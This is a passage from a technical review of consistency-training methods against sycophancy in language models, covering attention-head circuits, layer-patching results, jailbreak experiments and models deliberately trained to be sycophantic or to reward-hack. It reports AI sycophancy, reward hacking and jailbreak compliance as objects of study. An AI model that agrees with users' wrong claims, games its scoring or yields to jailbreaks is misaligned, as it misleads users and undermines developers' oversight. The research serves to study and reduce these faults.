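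A trainer could penalise this rise at the output:

> *L* = (*abc*)²
>
> d*L*/d*a* = 2*ab*²*c*² = 4
>
> d*L*/d*b* = 2*a*²*bc*² = 1

Training at first reduces *a* four times as fast as *b*, although the loss applies after the second layer. The gradient for *a* is larger only because *b* is larger. The first layer isn't more responsible for the opinion's effect, since setting either weight to zero would remove it.

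Penalising the first layer's output, (*ac*)², would also work, and it would change only *a*. Penalising the final output with *a* frozen would work too, and it would change only *b*. All three trainers would succeed, but each could identify a different part of the network as the source of the problem.

In a transformer, a loss at one layer can change the weights of that layer and every layer before it. BCT's loss applies to the model's output, so it can change any layer. ACT's loss applies at every layer, which probably favours early changes. A change in layer 5 that stops the opinion from affecting how the model represents the question lowers the loss at layer 5 and all later layers, whereas a change in layer 20 doesn't affect the loss at the first 19. If ACT turns out to work through early layers, this may be why.

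### Restricting the weights or the loss

Irpan and colleagues used ACT to train only the later half of Gemma 2 2B's layers. The harmonic mean of resistance and accuracy was 0.600, compared with 0.612 when they trained all the layers and 0.543 before training. Training only the later layers achieved about three quarters of the gain in resistance from training them all, so most of that gain doesn't require changing the early layers. The early layers could still contribute to sycophancy. With their weights frozen, they presumably kept copying the opinion into their representation of the question, and the later layers learned to rely on it less.

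Gautam and colleagues instead trained Gemma 3 4B with a loss that compared the clean and wrapped runs in only some of the layers. The table gives the BRR on MMLU questions.

| Layers in the loss | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.532 | 0.517 |
| All | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Last half | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Last quarter | 0.108 | below 0.001 |

They infer from the MLPCT results that sycophancy circuits span all the layers, and from the AttCT results that the useful signal may be concentrated in the late layers. The differences in BRR are too small to support either conclusion. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single BRR was between 0.014 and 0.020. The three AttCT results are therefore indistinguishable, and chance could explain much of the spread in the MLPCT results. Giving later layers more weight in the loss changed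 MLPCT's BRR by at most 0.004.

Limiting the AttCT loss to the last quarter of the layers did give a clearer advantage on the opinion questions, where 71.4% of answers matched the user's views, compared with 76.6% when the loss covered every layer. But even a real advantage would only mean that the late layers are a good place to measure the difference between the two runs. The model could still reduce that difference by changing its early layers.

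The same caution applies to the finding that copying ACT's residual stream at layer 26 into the original model restored 78% of the corrected answers. Gautam and colleagues copied the stream at the last prompt token, and layer 26 is about three quarters of the way through Gemma 3 4B. Copying the stream after the final layer would have restored every corrected answer, regardless of how ACT had produced it, so recovery has to approach 100% near the end of the network. The experiment shows how early recovery rises, and recovery was highest for layers 22 to 32.

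Copies into early layers had little effect, but ACT may still have changed those layers. Early in the network, the last token contains little information about the question. The original model's later heads then copy that information from positions that the user's opinion has already affected.

### The heads that carry the cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the path by which a cue changes a model's answer. They collected questions that a model answered correctly without a cue but answered with the suggested option when the cue was present. They then patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output at the last prompt token with its output from the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many correct answers this restored and patched the top-ranked ones together.

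They divide the heads into readers and writers. A reader's attention from the last prompt token is usually strongest on the letter of the cued option, such as the "A" in "(A)". A writer attends mostly to other tokens, but patching it repairs many answers. They propose that readers pick up the letter and writers then turn it into a preference for that option.

Some direct evidence from Gemma 2 2B supports this sequence. Patching three early readers repaired 17 of 76 answers, but only one when the researchers held the writers at their wrapped-prompt values, so the readers' effect seems to pass through the writers. However, patching three random heads from the same layers repaired 10 answers, or three with the writers held, so the effect of other heads seems to pass through the writers too. The writers may therefore be part of the model's general mechanism for choosing an option. The label "reader"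 is also imprecise, because the cued letter appears among the answer options too, and a head may attend to it simply because the model is about to choose it.

The better-supported finding is that different cues act through many of the same heads. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight heads repaired 69% to 92% of the errors caused by four kinds of cue (a user's suggestion, a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact and a wrongly labelled example), while eight random heads repaired at most 8%. In two of the models, heads chosen without one kind of cue still repaired 60% to 98% of the errors that cue caused. The circuit was less compact in Qwen 2.5 14B, where the best eight heads repaired only 44%.

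In their comparison of training methods, Gupta and colleagues used this circuit to examine models after consistency training. They patched seven heads in Gemma 2 2B, spread over layers 13 to 18 of 26, and three heads in Llama 3.1 8B, in layers 15, 17 and 18 of 32 (counting from zero). They did this on the questions where each trained model still gave in to a cue, and the table gives the percentage of these errors that patching repaired.

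| Model | Gemma, circuit heads | Gemma, best random heads | Llama, circuit heads | Llama, best random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82 | 7 | 65 | 7 |
| BCT | 84 | 6 | 60 | 5 |
| ACT | 84 | 6 | 68 | 7 |
| AttCT | 86 | 7 | 69 | 5 |
| RMCT | 91 | 12 | 81 | 7 |

After training, patching these heads repaired about as large a share of the remaining errors as before, or more. If training had dismantled the circuit, those errors would come by other routes and patching would repair few of them. Most of the errors involved untrained cues, but the result was similar for the trained cue alone, where patching repaired 72% to 97% of errors. Some of these samples are tiny, and Llama had only five such errors left after RMCT. BCT's slightly lower figure on Llama is probably not meaningful, since without the two cues that use worked examples, which are awkward to score, patching repaired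 67% of errors after BCT and 63% in the original model.

The test covers only the questions on which training failed, so the figures would look the same even if a method had disconnected the circuit on the questions it corrected. Patching also restores whatever the heads normally contribute to the right answer, so it might repair an error even if part of the cue's influence took another route. Random heads are a weak control for this, and a better one would be heads that matter for answering multiple-choice questions in general but don't respond to cues.

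### Which layers contain the fix

To find where training had made the difference, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. They then compared how often the mixed model and the fully trained model resisted the cue on questions where the original model had given in. The table gives the mixed model's rate as a percentage of the trained model's. For example, if the trained model resists 80% of these cues and the mixed model resists 40%, the table shows 50%, meaning that the block reproduced half of the improvement.

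| Model and method | Early layers | Layers just before the circuit | Circuit layers | Layers after the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49 | 71 | 29 | 3 |
| Gemma, ACT | 49 | 51 | 38 | 2 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 60 | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama, BCT | 71 | 72 | 28 | 25 |
| Llama, ACT | 73 | 70 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama, AttCT | 72 | 70 | 14 | 7 |

The shares in a row can add up to more than 100%, because two blocks can each correct the same answer on their own. For ACT and AttCT, either block before the circuit reproduces about half to three quarters of the fix, and the layers after the circuit reproduce almost none of it. The test can't be applied to RMCT, which also trained MLP and output weights.

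BCT behaves the same way on Gemma, even though its loss applies only after the last layer. On Llama, the layers after the circuit reproduce a quarter of BCT's fix (95% interval 15% to 36%). This is only a difference of degree, since either early block still reproduces more than 70%. The Llama figures also come from a single training run per method. The mixed BCT model matches its trained model less closely than the mixed ACT model does. On the questions that the trained model itself corrected, the early layers reproduce 51% of BCT's fix on Llama, compared with 69% of ACT's.

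The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. For Gemma, Gupta and colleagues averaged the depth of the changes to what the attention heads copy, counting larger changes more heavily. The average was about layer 20 for BCT, yet the layers from 19 onwards reproduce only 3% of its fix. ACT's average moved from layer 10 to layer 17 with a higher learning rate, but its effect on the trained cue hardly changed.

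It is less clear how the early changes weaken the cue. When questions contained the trained cue, Gemma's early readers attended to it about 20% less than before training on the questions that ACT and AttCT corrected, and at most 2% less on those where the model still gave in. This suggests that less information about the cue reaches the readers. But the contrast disappears when all six kinds of cue are pooled, and the 20% drop is only about a quarter of the gap in attention between questions where the original model gave in and questions where it resisted. Other changes, such as changes in what the heads copy, probably matter too.

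These results fit with the layer-26 experiment if the cue's influence moves through the network in stages. Early layers copy information about the opinion into later tokens, and heads in the middle layers bring it to the last prompt token, where the residual stream then favours one option. Training mostly weakens the early stages, so less of this information reaches the later ones. By layer 26 of Gemma 3 4B, the result has reached the last token, so copying the residual stream from there restores the answer even if the changed weights are in much earlier layers. This account combines experiments on different Gemma models, and nobody has run all of these tests on a single model.

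The circuit's location also explains why Irpan and colleagues could freeze the first half of the network. The circuit starts at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, where the later half begins, so training could still reduce the circuit's response to its input, though not the input itself.

The claim that BCT and ACT learn different solutions is too broad, because the evidence for it doesn't measure what happens to the cue at particular heads. Two methods can weaken the same signal before it reaches the same heads while shifting the rest of the activations in unrelated directions. This is the most likely explanation for Gemma 2 2B, where BCT worked well, but on Llama, part of BCT's effect seems to occur later in the network.

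### Pretraining or alignment tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and alignment tuning then makes it an assistant. If alignment tuning creates the sensitivity to cues, developers might avoid the problem by changing that stage. Two studies from the same group offer conflicting evidence on whether alignment tuning is the source.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026) that alignment tuning is largely responsible for sensitivity to cues. They compared pretrained and aligned versions of five models and counted the questions on which a cue made the model switch from the right answer to the cued one. Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had 11 such cases, and the aligned version had about 5,950. Three other families showed a similar gap. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, with 5,580 cases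 before alignment and about 3,680 after.

Those counts depend on the model answering correctly without the cue, which pretrained models often can't do when the prompt contains special chat markers. The July study gave both versions of each model identical prompts. In October, Gupta and colleagues tested both versions in chat format and in plain text, on questions that both answered correctly without the cue. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which a cue made the model switch to the cued option.

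| Model | Plain text, pretrained | Plain text, aligned | Chat, pretrained | Chat, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25 | 8 | 21 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

In plain text, the pretrained models often give in, and in most families alignment makes them more resistant. The format also helps to explain the exception in the July study. Pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B could answer many more questions in chat format than the other pretrained models, with 207 in the comparison against 31 to 88 for the others. According to the July study, Qwen's pretraining data included text generated by aligned models, which may be how it learned the format.

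In the July study, Gupta and colleagues also looked at activations. They took the prompts on which an aligned model had given in or resisted, ran the pretrained model on them and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two groups. They scored each direction by how often it ranks a random prompt from the first group above one from the second, so 0.5 is chance. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted the score of the same test on clean prompts. In the four families other than Qwen, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.09. In aligned models, the directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 higher than random ones.

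The comparison exaggerates the difference because only the pretrained models' figure has the clean-prompt score subtracted. For a user's suggested answer, the raw scores were 0.70 in the pretrained models and 0.83 in the aligned ones, a much smaller gap. For five other biases, the raw scores averaged 0.54 and 0.73. The pretrained models were also at a disadvantage because the labels came from the aligned models' answers, and a pretrained model may be swayed on different questions. Still, the directions hardly matched, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10, so alignment seems to change how models represent whether a cue will succeed.

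The October study has more direct evidence that the heads already exist after pretraining. The researchers put eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, which made the pretrained Llama model follow cues in chat format without any change to its weights. Patching six heads that they had identified in the aligned version undid 53% of the switches that appeared with these turns, while patching random heads undid 2% on average.

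After fine-tuning on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the same pretrained model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on 939,000 examples. Patching eight heads from the aligned version undid 54% to 73% of the first model's errors. The fine-tuning lasted only fifty steps, so it is unlikely to have built such a circuit from scratch.

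Gupta and colleagues also copied weights in the other direction, replacing the query and output weights of an aligned model's reader and writer heads with those from the pretrained model. The aligned model then chose the cued option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. The copied heads still received inputs from aligned layers, so the test shows only that alignment did not put the behaviour into those weights. Copying the aligned model's first 12 layers into the pretrained model raised the rate from 21% to 90%. It also made the pretrained model far better at answering questions without cues in chat format, and a cue can change a right answer only if the model would give one without it.

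Later stages of post-training can make models more sensitive to cues. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of two openly documented model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and found that cues had more influence afterward in 12 of 13 tests. They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first reader. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu, which starts from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, those six layers are 10 to 15. They nearly match layers 9 to 14 in Llama, the block just before the circuit, and that block reproduced about 70% of the consistency-training fix. Reinforcement learning and consistency training may therefore adjust the same part of the network in opposite directions.

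Together, the studies suggest that the heads form during pretraining and that later training determines when and how strongly they act. The July conclusion applies to how readily an assistant follows cues in a chat, but not to whether the circuit exists.

Other groups have also traced sycophancy to small sets of attention heads, including Genadi and colleagues in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). Gupta and colleagues report that their strongest heads in OLMo 2 7B and an earlier version of Llama are also the main "persuasion" heads that Sun and colleagues found in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026). This independent support is useful because the circuit study, the July study and the comparison of training methods share authors and draw on the same benchmark. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Pandey found many of the relevant heads in pretrained models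 and reported that alignment "masks but does not remove" a related circuit, much as consistency training leaves the cue circuit in use.

### Open answers and jailbreaks

The cue circuit explains much less when the model answers in its own words. Gupta and colleagues gave models trivia questions along with a user's wrong belief and measured whether the model then favoured the wrong answer. Patching the circuit repaired 16% of the errors in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B it repaired 7%, barely more than the best random set. Patching had a larger effect when the user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, reversing 75% of Gemma's retractions and 44% of Llama's. Everyday sycophancy may therefore depend partly on components that the multiple-choice tests don't reveal.

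Gautam and colleagues began with the hypothesis that a model complies with a jailbreak because the tokens of the harmful request attend too much to the surrounding jailbreak text. They combined 200 harmful requests with several well-known jailbreaks and with harmless wording, and ran three open models on them. For each model, they kept the requests it refused when asked plainly.

The jailbreaks drew attention away from the request, but they did so equally whether the model complied or refused. The two outcomes also didn't differ in how evenly the heads spread their attention or in how much the heads' inputs changed. The amount of attention a jailbreak receives therefore doesn't explain whether it works. Yet AttCT, which trains attention patterns, halved compliance on one jailbreak test for both Gemma 3 models. The two results come from different models, but they illustrate again that a loss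 can work even when it doesn't target the cause of the problem.

In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues gave three models the same jailbreak prompt and sampled 100 responses from each. For Llama and Gemma, simple predictors trained on the activations could predict early in a response whether the model would comply. The researchers take this as a sign that internal representations explain compliance better than attention does. But because the prompt never changed, a model's runs differed only in the words it had already written. A predictor could succeed by detecting that a response had begun with "I cannot", which would not show which part of the network determines compliance.

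The last experiment intervened on individual attention heads. Weakening the chosen heads or shifting their attention had small and inconsistent effects. Removing the outputs of the most influential heads reduced compliance with new jailbreak prompts and left responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged. Some heads are evidently needed for the jailbreaks to work, but they might support role-play or instruction-following in general. The researchers ran these tests on models without consistency training and did not check whether ACT or BCT changes the same heads.

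## What neither method teaches: correct cues, new positions and already sycophantic models

Neither BCT's loss nor ACT's depends on whether the cue is right. Write *q* for the question, *h* for the cue, π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the original model's. BCT's average loss is lowest when

> π(answer | *q*, *h*) = π₀(answer | *q*) for every cue *h*

The cue appears only on the left, so the ideal model ignores it. ACT has the same ideal, with activations in place of probabilities.

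Suppose a model wrongly answers (A), oxygen, to the clean question about the atmosphere, and a user writes "I think the answer is (B)", which is correct. The hint raises the probability of (B) to 0.70 and leaves (A) at 0.25. BCT's target is the clean answer, (A), so the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and training pushes the model away from the right answer. ACT pulls the activations towards the ones that produced (A).

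### Correct and wrong cues lose the same influence

Gupta and colleagues measured this effect when they compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added hints to 400 new questions, using six wordings and four positions in the prompt. Each hint named either the correct option (a helpful cue) or a wrong one (a harmful cue). They call a method selective if it lowers how often the model follows harmful cues by at least five points, and lowers how often it follows helpful cues by at most half as much.

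The researchers recorded their predictions in an append-only file before each experiment. They predicted that every method would make correct cues less effective, and this held in every training run on both models. Overall, though, only 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched their predictions.

The clearest comparison, which was not planned in advance, uses questions that the model answers wrongly without a cue. Each question came with either a hint naming the correct option or a hint naming a different wrong one. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model chose the hinted option when the hint came before the answer options.

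| Model and method | Correct hint, before training | After | Wrong hint, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 | 6 | 57 | 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 | 9 | 58 | 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 | 24 | 57 | 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 | 18 | 57 | 15 |

AttCT and RMCT followed the same pattern. Across the four methods, the drop for the correct hint ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for the wrong hint.

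The broader test covers all positions and compares harmful cues (wrong hints on questions the model knows) with helpful cues (correct hints on questions it doesn't). On Gemma, the rate of following helpful cues fell 1.26 times as much as the rate for harmful cues after BCT, and 1.23 times as much after ACT. On Llama, the ratio was 1.33 after ACT. The worst result was for BCT on Llama, where helpful-cue following fell by 15 points and harmful-cue following by only 4. These ratios are inflated because the models followed helpful cues more often before training. Relative to the starting rates, the two declines were about the same on Gemma, and the decline for helpful cues was slightly smaller after ACT on Llama.

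Gupta and colleagues found the same lack of selectivity at neighbouring learning rates, which suggests that the rule for choosing learning rates didn't cause it, even though that rule never rewarded following a correct cue. They also cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna (2026) in which two much larger reasoning models, after training with a target equivalent to BCT's, agreed less often with a user who suggested the correct answer.

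### What a user who is right loses

Gemma answers about 45 of 100 such questions correctly without hints. Suppose a user offers a hint on each question and is right 70% of the time, whether or not Gemma knows the answer. Before training, Gemma follows about 66% of the correct hints on questions it would have missed, which adds 25 right answers. It also follows about 48% of the wrong hints on questions it knows, which loses 6, so it scores 64. After ACT, it follows 9% of those correct hints and 7% of those wrong hints, and it scores 48.

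When the user is right only 20% of the time, ACT raises the score from 35 to 43. It breaks even when the user is right about 37% of the time. For a model that answers 90 questions correctly by itself and follows hints at the same rates, the break-even point would be about 87%. So ignoring users hurts a weak model far more than a strong one, and both models tested are weak by current standards.

One reply to the selectivity criticism is that a hint without supporting evidence deserves no weight. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, since an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. On this view, a model that discounts correct and wrong hints equally is behaving properly. The training data also justify discounting the hints, because only 239 of the 1,213 (20%) named the correct answer, compared with the 25%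 expected from random guessing among four options.

This reply works for uninformative hints. But outside a benchmark, a user's unsupported statement often carries information, as when a nurse mentions which drug a patient received. A model that learns to discount hints may also discount well-supported claims.

Shapira and colleagues found signs of that second problem with other remedies. Claude Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions much better than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of those suggestions were correct. Prompts telling a model not to be sycophantic made it less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or credible sources.

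They also looked for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections. In two open models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophantic answers. General abilities hardly changed, but the models accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share some weights but not all.

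*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several training methods and for interventions on a running model. In its two-turn test, making a model yield less to unsupported pressure often made it revise its answers less in response to genuine evidence, and vice versa. Steering attention heads along a direction adjusted to separate the two behaviours gave modest improvements on some models.

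These results make it likely that BCT and ACT reduce useful updating, but they don't measure the reduction. Shapira and colleagues did not test consistency training, and the hints Gupta and colleagues used contain no evidence. BCT's effect may also depend on the form of the claim, since it made both of their models more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option.

### Targets that depend on whether the cue is right

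If the targets cause the problem, better targets might fix it. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose targets sometimes follow the cue.

The first, Bayes-BCT, treats the hint as evidence from a source that is right with probability *r*. For a question with *K* options, it multiplies the original model's clean probability for the hinted option by *r*, multiplies the probability of each other option by (1 − *r*)/(*K* − 1), and rescales the results to sum to one. It then samples the target answer from these probabilities. With four options, *r* = 0.8 and a hint of (A), the target will be (A) 89% of the time if the model gave (A) a probability of 0.40 on the clean prompt, but 27% of the time if it gave (A) only 0.03. A model trained this way should follow hints mainly when it is unsure.

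The second version, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's clean answer if that is right, replaces a wrong clean answer if the hint is right, and drops the question if both are wrong.

The table shows how many percentage points of cue following each version removed on Gemma, averaged over all positions.

| Training | Drop in helpful-cue following | Drop in harmful-cue following |
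|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38 | 30 |
| Bayes-BCT, *r* = 0.5 | 31 | 23 |
| Bayes-BCT, *r* = 0.8 | 28 | 19 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24 | 23 |

Both versions preserved more of the model's tendency to follow helpful cues, but mostly by weakening the training's overall effect. On Llama, neither clearly reduced how often the model followed harmful cues over all positions. Bayes-BCT was handicapped by its assumption that hints were right 50% or 80% of the time, when the real figure was 20%.

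The failure of gold-gated BCT is more informative, because its targets were always correct. Correct and wrong hints have the same wording, so the model can tell them apart only by judging whether the named option is plausible. Gold-gated BCT also had few examples of the behaviour it was supposed to preserve. On Gemma, 144 targets trained the model to accept a correction, while roughly 450 trained it to resist a wrong hint. The one sign of progress was in the same-question comparison, where the trained Gemma followed 21% of correct hints and 11% of wrong ones, a larger relative gap than the 61% and 58% before training.

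### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can reward the right answer directly instead of agreement with the clean prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained models on questions with a claim such as "90% of people choose X", which was right half the time. Apart from a small bonus for using the required format, the reward was:

| Model's answer | Cue is right | Cue is wrong |
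|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 + γ₁ |
| The wrong answer that the cue names | (cannot happen) | −γ₁ |
| Another wrong answer | −γ₂ | 0 |

The positive constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the bonus and the penalties. Unlike consistency training, this reward never favours repeating a wrong clean answer when the user has named the right one.

After training, the accuracy of Qwen3 4B on two-option test questions rose from 77.0% to 84.4% without a cue, from 70.1% to 83.3% with a wrong cue and from 83.8% to 91.9% with a correct one. A correct cue still added about seven points, while the drop in accuracy from a wrong cue shrank from seven points to one. The trained model thus seemed selective on the test questions, but the pattern reversed on the validation questions, where it scored 80.8% without a cue, 78.3% with a correct cue and 68.7% with a wrong one.

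Wang and colleagues don't claim to teach a model when to trust a cue. With two options, a cue that is right half the time carries no information, and they state that the best strategy under their reward is to ignore it. The training protects accuracy, and the balance of right and wrong cues matters for this. When they trained only on wrong cues, the model learned to oppose the majority, and the share of answers that stayed the same after a correct cue fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. With balanced cues, it was 89.7%.

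The method requires someone to supply the correct answers, so it gives up the main convenience of consistency training. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with BCT or ACT, so its advantage over them is unproven. To learn to weigh cues sensibly, a model would probably need training examples in which some visible feature, such as a cited source or a checkable calculation, indicates which cues deserve trust.

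### Cues in new positions

Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. In the atmosphere example, the test positions would be before the question, between the question and the options, after the options, and at the end, after the instruction to answer with a letter. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced harmful-cue following. Negative numbers mean the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original.

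| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

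Training worked less well on late cues even when they were no stronger than early ones. Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the effect of those placed before the options and 17% of the effect of those placed after them. Late cues were stronger overall, and the original Gemma followed 88% of wrong cues at the end and 49% at the front. Most methods reduced the influence of hints in new wordings about as much as that of familiar ones.

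ACT's loss explains part of this. Every training cue came before the question, so training could remove most of the loss by keeping the cue from affecting the activations at the question's tokens. A cue placed after the question can act only through the few closing tokens. Those tokens made up a small share of the training average, so weakening the cue's direct effect on them would have lowered the loss only slightly. This fits the finding that most of ACT's effect comes from layers before the cue circuit.

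BCT has no shared suffix, but it also lost most of its effect when cues came at the end of the prompt, so the training data must matter too. A model that has seen cues only at the front can satisfy BCT's loss by weakening the pathway through which those cues affect its answer. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training BCT with each cue placed randomly at one of the four positions. BCT then reduced harmful-cue following for cues at the end by 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues at the front fell from 72% to 38%.

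Even with all its training cues at the front of the prompt rather than in varied positions, the response-only version of BCT removed 85% of the effect of cues at the end on Gemma. Its other differences from standard BCT may have contributed. It also lowered Gemma's MMLU accuracy from 59.6% to 53.6%.

Neither remedy made BCT selective between helpful and harmful cues. On Gemma, training with varied positions lowered helpful-cue following by 67 points and harmful-cue following by 53. The response-only version lowered them by 65 and 57 points, respectively. A version of BCT that works wherever the cue appears in the prompt also makes the model ignore correct users in all those positions.

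Gupta and colleagues did not train ACT with varied cue positions. If the cue came at the end, the suffix would contain only the closing tokens, but all of the loss would fall on the direct route. Shah and colleagues succeeded against jailbreaks with about six such tokens, which suggests that this could work.

On Llama, RMCT depended least on position, and it was the reason one of the predictions failed. On Gemma, it appeared robust mostly because that model tended to answer (D). With a stricter count that corrects for this tendency, RMCT removed 18% of the effect just after the options and 10% at the end, compared with 36% and 14% for BCT.

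### Relapse after further training

Gupta and colleagues measured what share of the original improvement disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. On Gemma, ACT had lowered harmful-cue following by 24.9 points. The further training raised it by 8.9 points, so ACT lost about 36% of its improvement. BCT lost 19%.

The same fine-tuning raised the untreated Gemma's rate by 9.9 points, compared with 8.9 points for the ACT model. After subtracting this general effect, no method showed a clear relapse on Gemma, while ACT lost 16% of its improvement on Llama. All three training runs showed some loss, but the uncertainty range included zero.

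Resistance to untrained cues was more fragile after ACT than after BCT. On Gemma, further training erased all of ACT's improvement on these cues but only 14% of BCT's. ACT still lost 42% with the general effect subtracted. The comparison may favour BCT because its training had already included instructions from the same source file.

### Models that are already sycophantic

Africa and Mani warned that consistency training can entrench a fault, and they tested seven consistency training methods on models that they had deliberately given a fault. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on about 20 arithmetic problems in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirmed it. Models trained this way then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

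The table shows the results of applying ACT and BCT to models with four faults. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad advice. The models with spurious correlations had learned to predict a restaurant review's rating from whether it mentioned the ambience.

| Fault | ACT: runs that reduced it | ACT: average change, points | BCT: runs that reduced it | BCT: average change, points |
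|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +18.8 | 7 of 20 | +10.0 |
| Reward hacking | 20 of 20 | −55.2 | 19 of 20 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 19 of 20 | −17.2 | 19 of 20 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 6 of 20 | +9.5 | 14 of 20 | −13.2 |

ACT and BCT both tend to increase sycophancy, but only ACT's increases are too consistent to be chance. Across all seven methods, only 43 of 174 runs made a sycophantic model less sycophantic.

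Africa and Mani prove when consistency methods that sample several answers to a prompt, score them and train on the highest-scoring one will amplify a fault. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be faulty, selection makes the fault more common, and sampling more answers increases the effect. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and those answers always score higher than the rest. With three samples, the chance that the chosen answer agrees is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If faulty answers tend to score lower, selection reduces the fault.

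The proof is sound but explains little of the test results. In most tests, the share of faulty answers varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores, and training on a single unselected answer often worked as well as selecting among many. The proof also doesn't apply to BCT or ACT, which don't select answers.

Their broader hypothesis is that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is stable across different versions of a prompt and weakens behaviour that appears only in some. To support this, they found that a small and a large Llama model's answers differed about ten times as much on reward-hacking prompts as on sycophancy prompts. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to several versions of a prompt.

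BCT and ACT move a model's behaviour on the wrapped prompt towards its behaviour on the clean one, so they help only if the clean behaviour is better. If a model endorses a wrong answer 40% of the time with a cue and 5% without it, training should lower the first rate. If the rates are 78% with the cue and 90% without it, training should raise the first rate. Africa and Mani use this to explain why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, whose ordinary models usually answered clean prompts well.

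The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the paper's own data well. In the sycophancy pair that the paper prints, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor and doesn't include an answer from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. Damage to the models may account for part of the result. Average MMLU accuracy was 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. (For the other methods, the average is about 52% in one of the paper's tables and 33% in another, though both cover the same 482 runs.) The sycophancy judge could choose only between "agreed" and "corrected". A model too damaged to work out the right answer can't correct the user, so the judge may have counted some of its confused replies as agreement. The same damage could also have made the methods look more effective against reward hacking than they were.

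The paper's BCT also seems to differ from the usual method. The main text describes training on a sampled answer, but the appendix describes matching the model's probabilities at overlapping positions near the ends of the two prompts. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about applying consistency training to a faulty model than as a measure of how much harm standard BCT would do.

Instruction tuning seems to offer some protection. When Africa and Mani made the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, the five methods that train on the model's own answers increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained version and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. Africa and Mani did not report this comparison for ACT or BCT.
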